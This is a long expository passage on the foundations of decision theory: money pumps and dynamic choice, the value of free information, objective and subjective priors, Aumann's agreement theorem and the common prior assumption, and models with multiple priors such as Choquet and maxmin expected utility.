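P2 lets a person plan now what to do if an event happens, but it leaves open whether she will still want to do it when the time comes. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) illustrates the problem with Frieda, who has Allais's preferences and cares only about money. With the prizes from Savage's version, she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Suppose she chooses only after learning something about the ticket.

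```
Draw one of 100 tickets
├── Tickets 12–100: $0
└── Tickets 1–11: Frieda chooses
    ├── Safe: $500,000
    └── Risky
        ├── Tickets 2–11: $2,500,000
        └── Ticket 1: $0
```

Planning to choose "safe" amounts to taking Gamble 3, and planning to choose "risky" amounts to taking Gamble 4. Before the draw, she therefore wants to choose "risky". But if she learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, she has to give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Suppose that, like Savage, she would not. She will then choose "safe", and over the whole process she will have taken Gamble 3, which she liked less. (If she would take the risk at that point, the trouble arises with the other pair of gambles. She starts out wanting the certainty of Gamble 1, but will give it up halfway through.)

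Before the draw, an exploiter offers to remove the safe option for $100. Frieda knows she would otherwise take that option, and she prefers Gamble 4 less $100 to Gamble 3, so she pays. Whatever ticket comes up, she has $100 less than if she had refused the offer and chosen "risky" herself.

Gustafsson's pump for independence has this form. It requires only the five assumptions in the first list, which don't include completeness. But it supports only a weak version of independence, which forbids strict reversals like Frieda's. Defending the stronger version required for expected utility also takes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle.

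He uses a related pump against Ellsberg's preferences. Suppose a woman in effect holds Raiffa's Plan B, a bet on black if a fair coin lands heads and on red or yellow if it lands tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to replace black with red, or "red or yellow" with "black or yellow", for $1. She would accept either swap, so she expects to end up with Plan A less $1. Both plans have an even chance of winning, so she would rather pay 50 cents before the toss to keep Plan B and get no more offers. This also assumes that she won't choose the more expensive of two gambles with the same chances of the same prizes.

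Gustafsson found no true money pump for continuity, which requires a person to accept some small chance of death to get $1,000 instead of $10. If she refuses every such chance, she will pay a fixed fee to remove any risk of death, however small. The exploiter gives her almost nothing in return, but her risk of death does fall slightly, and someone who regards death as infinitely bad may think that worth the fee.

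### Hammond's argument and the ways out

*Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published by the economist Peter Hammond in 1988, gives an argument that doesn't depend on an exploiter. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond began from what he called an "almost unquestioned hypothesis", that people value acts by their consequences. Hammond took this to mean that the order of choices and chance events shouldn't matter, and that a person should choose in a decision tree as she would if she settled on a whole plan at the start. He called this requirement *consequentialism* and combined it with separability.

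Together they yield P2. Suppose Frieda will choose between f and g if event B happens, and will get h if it doesn't. By consequentialism, she chooses f after B exactly when she would choose fBh over gBh at the start. If h′ replaces h, her options after B are unchanged, so by separability she makes the same choice there. She therefore chooses fBh over gBh exactly when she chooses fBh′ over gBh′.

Hammond derived a complete and transitive ranking in the same way, and continuity then leads to expected utility. But he had to assume that a person's behavior is specified for every possible decision tree. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) shows that in a single tree, people with several priors can satisfy similar requirements just as well as expected utility maximizers can. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond also acknowledged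 that his original argument could not deal satisfactorily with events of probability zero. If B has probability zero, Frieda may be indifferent at the start between plans that differ only after B, yet strictly prefer one of them if B happens.

She can keep Allais's preferences by giving up either of Hammond's two main requirements.

| Way of choosing | Her choice if the ticket is between 1 and 11 | What she ends up with | What she gives up |
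|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | safe, as she predicted | Gamble 3 | consequentialism |
| Resolute | risky, because she planned it | Gamble 4 | separability |
| Tastes that depend on past risks | risky, because she now prefers it | Gamble 4 | separability |

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defended such people by arguing that the better plan was never available to them. On this view, Frieda can't be blamed for failing to get Gamble 4 if she could not rely on herself to choose "risky", though she still pays the $100.

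The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 for *resolute* choice, in which a person adopts a plan and sticks to it. Frieda then chooses "risky" and keeps her $100. Gustafsson objects that if she prefers the safe option at that point, all things considered, choosing "risky" is irrational. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she has admitted that something was wrong with the old ones.

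Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denied that Frieda's preference would change. Someone like her feels that a risk she has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. She has just run an 89 percent risk of getting nothing, and that risk affects how she ranks her remaining options. On this view she wants to choose "risky" both before and after the draw, so there is no conflict to exploit. The drawback is that two people with the same money, beliefs and remaining options may reasonably choose differently because of risks they ran earlier. Many people would call that a sunk-cost fallacy, but doing so comes close to assuming separability.

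*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* traces the dispute to an ambiguity about what Frieda's goals are. If her attitudes to gambles are among her goals, then after the draw she serves her goals at that time by choosing "safe", and an earlier preference gives her no reason to do otherwise. If only outcomes count, and gambles are merely ways of getting them, she can stick to her plan without sacrificing anything she ultimately wants. Taking the best means to her ends doesn't require her to obey P2 in either case.

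The first answer is also awkward for anyone who hopes to derive rules of choice from a person's goals. A woman who values security for its own sake might prefer a certain prize to a gamble that gives her something better in every state. If we can't criticize her goals, we can't even require her to avoid dominated options.

### Free information

The last argument rests on a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision for someone who follows Savage's theory. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found an early version of the argument in a 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Hosiasson. Ramsey left another in an unpublished note.

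Suppose that the cook's water test from earlier is free and that the egg has a one in nine chance of floating. Without the test, she breaks the egg into the bowl, for an expected utility of 9. With it, she will be 50 percent sure that the egg is good if it floats and 95 percent sure if it sinks.

| Result | Probability | Best act | Expected utility of the best act | Expected utility of the bowl |
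|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floats | 1/9 | saucer | 8 | 5 |
| Sinks | 8/9 | bowl | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Average | | | 9.33 | 9 |

The last column contains the proof. She could ignore the result and use the bowl anyway, which would give her the same 9 as before. Choosing the best act after each result can't do worse than that, and it does better if some result would change her mind.

The proof assumes that she will revise her probabilities by conditioning on what she learns, and will then maximize expected utility. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to people who learn something without becoming certain of it. The test must also not change the facts being tested, as a cook could by opening the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen and making it fall.

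Frieda's choices show how the result can fail under other theories. If she must choose between Gambles 3 and 4 immediately, she takes Gamble 4. If she first learns whether the ticket is between 1 and 11, she will choose "safe" and end up with Gamble 3. So she would pay not to find out, unless she is resolute or has the tastes that Machina described. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that the theorem also changes under several rival theories, including those that allow imprecise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* presents the imprecise case as a conflict between two attractive ideas, that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence and that rational people may have imprecise beliefs.

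Someone who follows Savage's postulates can also expect to be worse off for receiving information. In Seidenfeld and Schervish's example, whatever number a machine shows her, a woman will give up a guaranteed 35 for a gamble that she valued at 30 before seeing the number. By her earlier probabilities, seeing the number therefore lowers her expected utility. Good's proof that free information never lowers expected utility averages over the possible results. This works if there are finitely many of them or if probability is countably additive, but Savage's postulates guarantee neither condition.

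### From a possible loss to irrationality

For someone who only wants to avoid losses, getting rid of circular preferences may not be worth the effort if she is very unlikely to meet an exploiter who knows her preferences and controls the order of her choices. Gustafsson accepts this. He isn't trying to show that such preferences are likely to do any harm, and he infers irrationality from a possible loss only by assuming that rationality doesn't depend on luck.

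Losing out also can't always be irrational. Suppose a woman gets an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar to her winnings. She may stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she must return everything and pay a fee. Wherever she stops, she could have had a dollar more, so anyone who prefers more money to less must pass up a sure gain. Gustafsson therefore counts it as irrational only to pay for what one could have kept for free. That standard is still a principle about what reason requires, as are separability and the rule of precaution.

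None of these arguments derives its axiom from self-interest alone. The case against circular preferences is the strongest, because it assumes the least and because Mr. S. can protect himself only by sticking to a plan against his own preference or by caring about offers that are no longer available. The case for completeness is the weakest, because the woman with two careers can protect herself without doing either. This matters to researchers who use these arguments to predict how artificial agents will behave, because an agent can avoid every loss without having complete preferences.

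## Objective priors, subjective priors and the assumption of a shared prior

Someone who satisfies all of Savage's postulates has a prior, but the postulates don't determine which one, so two cooks could disagree about how likely an egg is to be rotten without either making a mistake. Some philosophers and statisticians have looked for rules that would assign the same prior to everyone with the same evidence. Economists adopted Savage's theory of personal probability, but most of their models give everyone the same prior.

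### Three views of probability

Savage sorted theories of probability into three classes:

- *Objectivistic*: a probability is a property of a repeatable process, such as tossing a particular coin, and only repetitions of the process are evidence about it.
- *Necessary*: a probability measures how strongly some propositions support another as a matter of logic, whatever anyone thinks. Keynes held this view in 1921.
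- *Personalistic*: a probability measures one person's confidence, and two reasonable people may differ even if they have the same evidence. This was the view of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage himself.

Savage complained that objectivistic views apply to too few events. On these views, the statement that France is very unlikely to become a monarchy within ten years has no meaning, because those ten years will happen only once. For the same reason, a statistician who holds such a view can't say how probable a hypothesis is, or which action has the highest expected income.

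De Finetti showed how subjectivists can interpret talk of a coin's unknown chance of heads, which seems to favor objectivists because nobody's personal probability is unknown to her in that way. A series of tosses is *exchangeable* for a person if the order of the results doesn't affect the probability she gives them, so that she finds heads-heads-tails exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that if an endless series is exchangeable for her, her probabilities are those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed chance θ of landing heads and has a prior over θ. "I don't know the chance, but it is at most one half" then means that, for every n, she gives n heads in a row a probability of at most ½ⁿ.

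Savage had no objection in principle to a necessary view. He described it as a personalistic view with so many extra criteria of consistency that they leave no room for individual judgment, and said he would welcome any criteria he had overlooked. But he conjectured that nobody could construct such a view, and could not say why. He noted that its two most prominent supporters, Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, had admitted that their work was unfinished.

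### Counting the cases

The oldest candidate for an extra criterion is the *principle of insufficient reason*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. It seems to work for three dice, which can land in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Savage used an urn containing two balls, each black or white, to show how it fails.

| How we count | Equally probable cases | Probability of one ball of each color |
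|---|---|---|
| By what the urn contains | two white, two black, one of each | 1/3 |
| By the first and second ball drawn | white-white, white-black, black-white, black-black | 1/2 |

The eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert is supposed to have counted cases in the first way for a coin. He said that heads might come up on the first toss, on the second, or not at all, and concluded that two tosses have a 2/3 chance of producing at least one head. The right answer is 3/4, and we can call his a mistake because we know how coins behave. But if we don't know how somebody filled the urn, we have no such grounds for preferring 1/2 to 1/3, and Savage declined to choose between them.

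He did see some truth in the principle. People who disagree about almost everything else agree that dice and well-shuffled cards are close to fair, and statisticians rely on this agreement when they draw random samples. But the agreement comes from long experience with dice and cards, and nobody has such experience with the urn. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* reports a criticism by the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that the principle doesn't distinguish between symmetry known from evidence and symmetry assumed out of ignorance. They also argue that it may be more rational to have no single prior than to pick one without evidence. Theories with several priors address this criticism.

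### Jeffreys's rule

The problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. If we know nothing about a coin's chance θ of landing heads and spread our probability evenly from 0 to 1, the probability that θ is below ½ is ½. But we could just as well describe the coin by θ², its chance of landing heads twice in a row. If we spread our probability evenly over θ² instead, the probability that θ is below ½ is ¼, because θ is below ½ exactly when θ² is below ¼.

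In 1946 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids this conflict. It makes the prior density proportional to

√I(θ),

where I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how well the experiment can distinguish θ from values close to it. For a coin toss, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and the prior density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). This puts about 20 percent of the probability on values of θ below 0.1, where an even spread puts 10 percent. Someone who applies the rule to θ² gets the same probabilities for the coin, because stretching part of the scale lowers √I there by exactly the factor needed to compensate. For example, she also finds that θ is below ½ with probability ½.

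The main objection to Jeffreys's rule is that the prior depends on which experiment we plan to do. Suppose twelve tosses of a coin produce three heads, the third of them on the last toss. If we had planned to toss the coin twelve times, the rule gives heads a probability of 3.5/13, or about 0.27, on the next toss. If we had planned to stop at the third head, it gives 3/12.5 = 0.24, even though the coin and the twelve results are the same. This conflicts with the *likelihood principle*, on which results matter only through how probable each hypothesis makes them. Giocoli quotes Savage as saying that this principle made him take Bayesian statistics seriously. Under the second plan, the prior also adds up to infinity instead of 1, so it isn't a probability in Savage's sense.

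### Jaynes's maximum entropy

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that we choose, from all the probabilities that fit what we know, those with the greatest *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when we are certain of one possibility and greatest when all are equally probable. Jaynes maximized it in the hope of assuming nothing beyond the information we have.

One of Jaynes's examples is a die whose rolls average 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The solution makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it.

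| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

When we know nothing, the rule makes all the cases equally probable, and we again have to decide how to count the cases in the urn. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a less obvious problem in 1971. Before a woman learns a die's average, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6, so her probability for "3 or 4" is 1/3. If she then learns that the average is 4.5, this falls to 0.114 + 0.165 = 0.279. It would fall below 1/3 for any average except 3.5. But her initial probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, as in the case of the cook who tests her egg in water. Numbers that are all below 1/3 can't average 1/3, so the rule must have made her certain from the start that the die's average was 3.5, even though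 she claimed to know nothing about the die.

Defenders of maximum entropy can answer that "the average is 4.5" is a constraint on her probabilities, not an event to which she had already given a probability. This answer isn't open to a follower of Savage, who must be able to rank bets on anything she might learn, including the average of the next million rolls. (Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favors hypotheses that a short computer program can describe, has its own arbitrary element, the choice of programming language.)

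### How evidence brings opinions together

Subjectivists reply that the choice of prior often matters little in the end. Suppose two people watch the same coin. Their priors over θ belong to the *Beta* family, in which the density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. This family makes the arithmetic easy, because after h heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is

(a + h)/(a + b + n).

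Beta(1, 1) is the even spread, and someone with the prior Beta(10, 1) strongly expects heads. The last column is for a third person, who is certain the coin is fair.

| Results so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(10, 1) | Certain that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 6 heads in 10 tosses | 0.583 | 0.762 | 0.500 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.598 | 0.631 | 0.500 |
| 6,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

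The first two people start 41 percentage points apart and end up almost together. The third never moves. By Bayes's rule, her probability for a hypothesis B after seeing results x is

P(B | x) = P(x | B)P(B)/P(x),

so if P(B) is zero, it remains zero whatever the results are. She gave no probability to any bias in the coin, and 10,000 tosses can't change that.

Suppose two people have countably additive probabilities and agree about which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that each is then certain that, as they both see more of the same series of observations, their probabilities for everything about the rest of the series will converge.

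Savage's postulates guarantee neither of these conditions. They allow priors that are only finitely additive, and they let two people disagree about what is practically impossible. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Someone with the prior Beta(10,000, 1) meets its conditions, but after 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses she still gives heads a probability of 0.8. Savage acknowledged that for practically any program of observations fixed in advance, we can find two opinions, neither extreme, that the observations probably won't bring together.

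Another gap is that the theorem covers only what people will later observe. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, note that the usual results on agreement assume people know how to interpret the evidence, and they study people who don't. Suppose 70 percent of a restaurant's reviews are favorable. Two diners both think a good restaurant is twice as likely to get that rate as a bad one that pays for praise. If they started with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 that the restaurant is good, they now have 0.67 and 0.89. Another million reviews will only confirm the 70 percent. The diners agree about what the next review will probably look like but still disagree about the food, and most disagreements people care about are of this second kind.

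### How economists came to adopt Savage

Giocoli traces the failure of Savage's plan for statistics to the last chapters of *The Foundations of Statistics*. Savage could partly justify point estimation, which gives a single best guess of an unknown quantity, as a way of choosing an act. He could find no such use for interval estimation, which gives a range of plausible values. Savage wrote that if a person has to act on one value, knowing the range could at most satisfy "idle curiosity", and the book then stops without a conclusion.

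Giocoli finds it puzzling that economists adopted Savage's theory so readily. Savage meant it as advice for statisticians, not as a description of buyers and sellers. Most statisticians kept using older methods, and by 1957 economists could choose among several other rules for decisions under uncertainty, including some for people who know nothing about the probabilities.

He offers two conjectures. The first is that the theory completed a change that economists had already begun. They had gradually stopped defining rationality as the pursuit of self-interest and come to define it as consistency, first among preferences and then among choices. Savage extended this definition to beliefs, which economists had mostly left to psychologists.

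The second conjecture is that the theory spread through business schools. Robert Schlaifer, a historian assigned to teach statistics at Harvard Business School, concluded that the standard methods didn't help managers make decisions. He worked out a Bayesian approach without having read Savage, and then began working with Howard Raiffa. In 1960 and 1961 Raiffa ran an eleven-month mathematics program, paid for by the Ford Foundation, in which he taught subjective probability to 40 professors from management schools. They included future deans of the Harvard, Stanford and Northwestern business schools. The two conjectures are compatible, and Giocoli presents both as needing more evidence.

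Savage described statistics as "the art of dealing with vagueness and interpersonal difference in decision situations". Economists kept his theory of individual choice but usually left out differences in belief between people.

### Harsanyi's games

John Harsanyi gave economists a strong reason to assume a shared prior. In three articles published in 1967 and 1968, he studied games in which players don't know one another's costs, tastes or information. A firm that doesn't know its rival's costs needs a belief about them. It also needs a belief about what the rival believes about the firm's costs, a belief about what the rival thinks the firm believes about the rival's costs, and so on without end.

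Harsanyi replaced this endless list with a single lottery. Each player has a *type*, which describes everything the player privately knows. The game begins as if chance drew all the types from one probability distribution, and each player then learns only their own. Suppose two firms may each have low or high costs, with these probabilities:

| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
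| Firm 1 has low costs | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm 1 has high costs | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 has low costs, its managers assign a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the rival having low costs too. They also know that a low-cost rival would assign the same probability to firm 1 having low costs, and that a high-cost rival would assign only 0.2. The four numbers in the table determine every later step in the list.

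The method would also work if each firm had its own table. Harsanyi argued that the tables should be the same, because differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. Economists call this the *Harsanyi doctrine* or the *common prior assumption*.

Economists made a still stronger assumption in the theory of *rational expectations*, which John Muth introduced in 1961. In this theory, people's probabilities match those in the economist's own model, so they are correct as well as shared. Suppose farmers together grow one unit of wheat for each dollar they expect a unit to sell for, and the price averages $12 minus the number of units grown. If they expect $4, they grow 4 units and the price averages $8. Only an expectation of $6 is right on average, so the economist assumes they all expect $6.

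### Why people with a common prior can't agree to disagree

An event is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, as Harsanyi's doctrine requires, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have very different evidence and never reveal it.

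His paper contains an example with four equally probable states, which we can treat as lottery tickets numbered 1 to 4. Someone has drawn ticket 1. Carol has learned only that the ticket is 1 or 2, and Dan has learned only that it isn't 4. Each knows what kind of information the other received. How probable is it that the ticket is 1 or 4?

| | Tickets still possible | Probability of "1 or 4" |
|---|---|---|
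| Carol | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| Dan | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |

Carol can work out that Dan's answer is 1/3, and Dan can work out that Carol's is 1/2. They know each other's probabilities and still differ, but the probabilities are not common knowledge. As far as Dan knows, the ticket could be 3. If it were, Carol could not rule out 4, so she would not know whether Dan's answer was 1/3 or 1.

Carol and Dan now tell each other their probabilities. Dan announces 1/3, so both know that they both know the ticket isn't 4. Carol announces that her answer is still 1/2. If the ticket were 3, Dan's announcement would have let her rule out 4, and she would have said 0, so Dan now rules out 3. That leaves tickets 1 and 2, so he changes his answer to 1/2.

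The proof starts with the set of tickets that remain possible given only what is common knowledge. If Carol's answer, q, is common knowledge, she would give the same answer whichever of these tickets were the right one. Her information divides the set into groups, and the event has probability q within every group, so it has probability q over the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Dan's answer. Since Carol and Dan use the same prior, the probability over the whole set is the same for both, and their answers must be equal.

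The last step fails if their priors differ. The people with the priors Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 1) can watch the same 100 tosses together and tell each other everything they think. It will then be common knowledge that the first gives heads a probability of 0.598 and the second 0.631.

Aumann saw that the theorem might count against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing, and know it. He did not think this was conclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic errors in handling evidence, such as ignoring unpleasant information. But if that is why they disagree, the theorem applies to few real people, whether or not they share a prior.

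Economists find the same conflict in financial markets. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982 that if people with a common prior have already made every trade that benefits them all, private information gives them no reason to trade again. A buyer would infer from the seller's willingness to sell that the seller had heard bad news. Yet investors trade heavily, and often seem to do so because they disagree.

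### Do the axioms support a common prior?

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists treat people's utilities as personal but not their probabilities. Savage derived both from one person's preferences in the same theorem. His seven postulates don't connect one person's preferences with another's, so they cannot require two people to share a prior or to have the same tastes.

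The question matters because Aumann had used the common prior to defend the idea of equilibrium in games. Hédoin (2016) illustrates this in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* with a game in which Carol and Dan each either yield or insist. The first number in each cell is Carol's utility and the second is Dan's.

| | Dan yields | Dan insists |
|---|---|---|
| Carol yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
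| Carol insists | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players give probability 1/3 to every outcome except the one in which both insist. If Carol is going to yield, she thinks Dan is equally likely to yield or insist, so yielding and insisting are both worth 2.5 to her. If she is going to insist, she is certain that Dan will yield, so insisting gets her 5 and yielding only 4. Dan's position is the same, so neither has a reason to change. This is a *correlated equilibrium*. Aumann proved in 1987 that players will be in a correlated equilibrium if they always maximize expected utility and share a prior over everything relevant, including their own choices.

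Without a common prior, Carol and Dan could each be certain that the other will yield. Both would then insist and get nothing. Each would be maximizing expected utility by their own probabilities without violating any of Savage's postulates, so the common prior, rather than the postulates, rules out this outcome.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul objected that Aumann's model does not make sense on either of two readings. On the first, the model describes only what the players believe now about the game and about one another. The prior then describes a time that never existed, and it is unclear what it means to say that the players shared it. On the second, the players really did have the same beliefs at an earlier time, but Gul calls this reading distinctly non-Bayesian. It also requires players to have probabilities for their own actions. These are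 hard to derive from bets because a person can win a bet on her own action by choosing it, which is also why Drèze's archer was hard to interpret.

Later results partly answer the first objection. Several theorists, including Morris and Yossi Feinberg, found a test that uses only current beliefs. If there are finitely many states, people's beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when no bet among them gives everyone a positive expected gain in every state. So the assumption does restrict people's current beliefs, but failing the test doesn't show that people are irrational.

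Suppose Carol thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and Dan thinks 0.4. A middleman sells Carol a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, for $58, and buys the same ticket from Dan for $42. The middleman makes $16 whether or not it rains. Carol and Dan each expect to gain $2, and neither has accepted a certain loss. A Dutch book shows that one person's prices conflict with each other, so the middleman's certain profit shows that the pair is incoherent only if we assume that the two of them should act like a single person.

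Aumann replied to Gul in the same year. Hanson (2006) summarizes this side of the dispute as the view that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so a common prior follows if everyone's rationality is common knowledge. Savage had considered this idea in 1954 and classed it as a necessary view of probability. He found it appealing but said he did not believe that it corresponded "even roughly with reality". Aumann's argument therefore needs a rule for what to believe on given evidence, and Jeffreys and Jaynes have not supplied one that everybody has reason to accept. Hédoin reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that Aumann's defense is purely formal and that it is hard to say what a common prior would be in practice.

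Hanson offers a different argument, based on where priors come from. Suppose twins learn that a random genetic difference made one of them optimistic about the stock market and the other pessimistic. Both accept that the difference has nothing to do with how the market will perform. It would be odd for the optimist to keep trusting his own prior when he could so easily have had his sister's. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. This argument is more persuasive than the bare claim that rationality requires a shared prior, but it adds a principle to Savage's seven postulates. People could also still disagree about the origins themselves, as the twins would if the optimist thought he had inherited good judgment.

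Many economists have a more practical reason for assuming a common prior. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, warn that models with different priors barely restrict how one person's beliefs relate to another's. An economist could then explain any trade by giving the buyer and the seller suitable opinions. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the claim that anything can happen without a common prior. The two people with Beta priors illustrate this. They start far apart, but after 10,000 tosses their probabilities for the next toss can't differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point, whatever the results were.

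## Missing information and theories with several priors

*Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2007) argues that a rational person need not have exactly one prior, an assumption usually shared by people who disagree about whether priors are objective or subjective. According to the paper, Savage's postulates are neither sufficient nor necessary for rationality, because someone can satisfy them all and hold absurd beliefs, and someone who lacks information can have good reason to violate them. Several theories now describe how people without a single prior might choose, and each gives up either completeness or P2.

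### The deluded student and the unknown lecture

A person's choices may satisfy every one of Savage's postulates even when his beliefs are deluded. Suppose a graduate student is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes's rule, but because he gave zero probability to being ordinary, he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to recognize his ideas. Gilboa and colleagues criticize economists for treating beliefs like tastes. A woman who buys a painting can misjudge how likely thieves are to steal it, but not which painting pleases her more.

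A follower of Savage can accept this half of the argument by adding a rule that beliefs must respect the evidence, but the other half is harder to accept. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a public lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". You have no idea whether these are enzymes, Abelian groups or grammatical structures in an ancient language. How probable is it that all cydophines are abordites? Both one half and one quarter may seem neutral. We get one quarter by counting four cases: the cydophines are a subclass of the abordites, the abordites are a subclass of the cydophines, the two don't overlap, or they are logically independent. Any number is consistent, but Gilboa and colleagues think it is irrational to pick one arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

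The cydophines example has low stakes, so they also consider a health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a new vaccine. It prevents deaths from a virus but also causes some, and nobody knows either rate. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. If she picks a prior arbitrarily and follows it, she will have no reason to give them for her decision. To add some numbers, suppose that three studies disagree.

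| Deaths per million babies | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vaccine | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| With the vaccine | 15 | 10 | 20 |

Gilboa and colleagues describe two common ways to decide in such cases. The official could keep to a default, such as current practice, unless she has good reason to depart from it. If the default is not to vaccinate and she requires all three studies to agree, she won't introduce the vaccine, because Study 1 counts against it. Or she could compare the worst cases. These are 80 deaths without the vaccine and 20 with it, so she would introduce it. Keeping to a default leaves her open to status quo bias, and comparing worst cases can violate P2.

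They don't claim that either method is perfectly rational. In their view, rationality requires both consistency and justification, which can conflict, so sometimes we can only ask which choice is *more* rational. They compare this to morality, where we may feel that we should give money to a beggar and also that equally poor people should get equal help, yet be unable to do both.

This is a good argument against treating the postulates as the whole of rationality, but the vaccine example is weaker than it looks. The exact prior often doesn't matter. If the official splits the probability she doesn't give Study 1 equally between the other two, she will vaccinate unless she gives Study 1 a probability above 8/9. Using the worst case also takes judgment, because she has to decide which studies are credible enough to count.

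The last objection from Gilboa and colleagues is that the postulates are less compelling when a theorist has to construct the states than when the problem itself supplies them. In Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls there are three states, one for each color. A person can easily imagine all eight bets on them, and after the draw she knows which state was true. In his two-urn problem, a state has to specify what she would draw from each urn. That makes four states and 16 possible bets, of which only four are on offer. To show that she has violated P2, we have to ask her about the event that one urn would yield a red ball and the other a black one. She draws from only one urn, so she will never find out whether this event happened. Similarly, a president deciding whether to go to war will never learn what the other choice would have led to.

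### Four theories and their verdicts on Ellsberg's bets

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the expected utility of a bet with known odds is the chance of winning it.

Schmeidler's 1989 theory replaces the probability with a *capacity* ν. A capacity assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and it never assigns an event less than it assigns to any part of that event. But it need not be additive. For example, a woman might have ν(red) = 1/3, ν(black) = ν(yellow) = 1/4 and ν(black or yellow) = 2/3, which is more than the sum of ν(black) and ν(yellow), 1/2. She might also have ν(red or black) = ν(red or yellow) = 7/12.

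To score an act, list its consequences from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ, and let Eₖ be the event that she gets one of the best k. Her *Choquet expected utility* is

u(x₁)ν(E₁) + u(x₂)[ν(E₂) − ν(E₁)] + … + u(xₙ)[ν(Eₙ) − ν(Eₙ₋₁)].

Suppose an act has a utility of 10 if the ball is black, 6 if it is red and 0 if it is yellow. The act scores 10 × 1/4 + 6 × (7/12 − 1/4) = 4.5. Yellow gets the remaining weight of 5/12 because it is the worst state for this act. If yellow were the best state, it would get only 1/4.

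Schmeidler worked in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, where independence takes the place of P2, and he kept independence only for acts that are *comonotonic*, meaning that no state is better than another under one act and worse under the other. An even mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow shows why. It gives her a one-half chance of the prize whichever of these colors comes up, so she wins with a known probability of 1/3. She prefers the mixture to either bet alone, each of which scores 1/4, because it removes the ambiguity. Full independence would rule out this preference. Comonotonic acts can't hedge each other in this way.

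Gilboa and Schmeidler's *maxmin* theory, also from 1989, gives the person a set C of priors and scores an act by its lowest expected utility:

min Σ P(s)u(f(s)), taken over every P in C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened independence so that it applies only when both acts are mixed with a *constant act*, which here means one that gives the same lottery in every state. They added an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. The resulting maxmin rule scores an act by its lowest expected utility over a set C of priors. If C allows any chance of black from 0 to 2/3, the bet on black scores 0, the bet on red 1/3, "black or yellow" 2/3, and "red or yellow" 1/3. C need not include every prior that the evidence allows. If it limits the chance of black to between 1/4 and 5/12, the rule gives the same scores as the capacity in the example.

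Truman Bewley, an American economist, gave up completeness instead. In a paper that he wrote in 1986 and published in 2002, f is at least as good as g only if

Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)) for every P in C.

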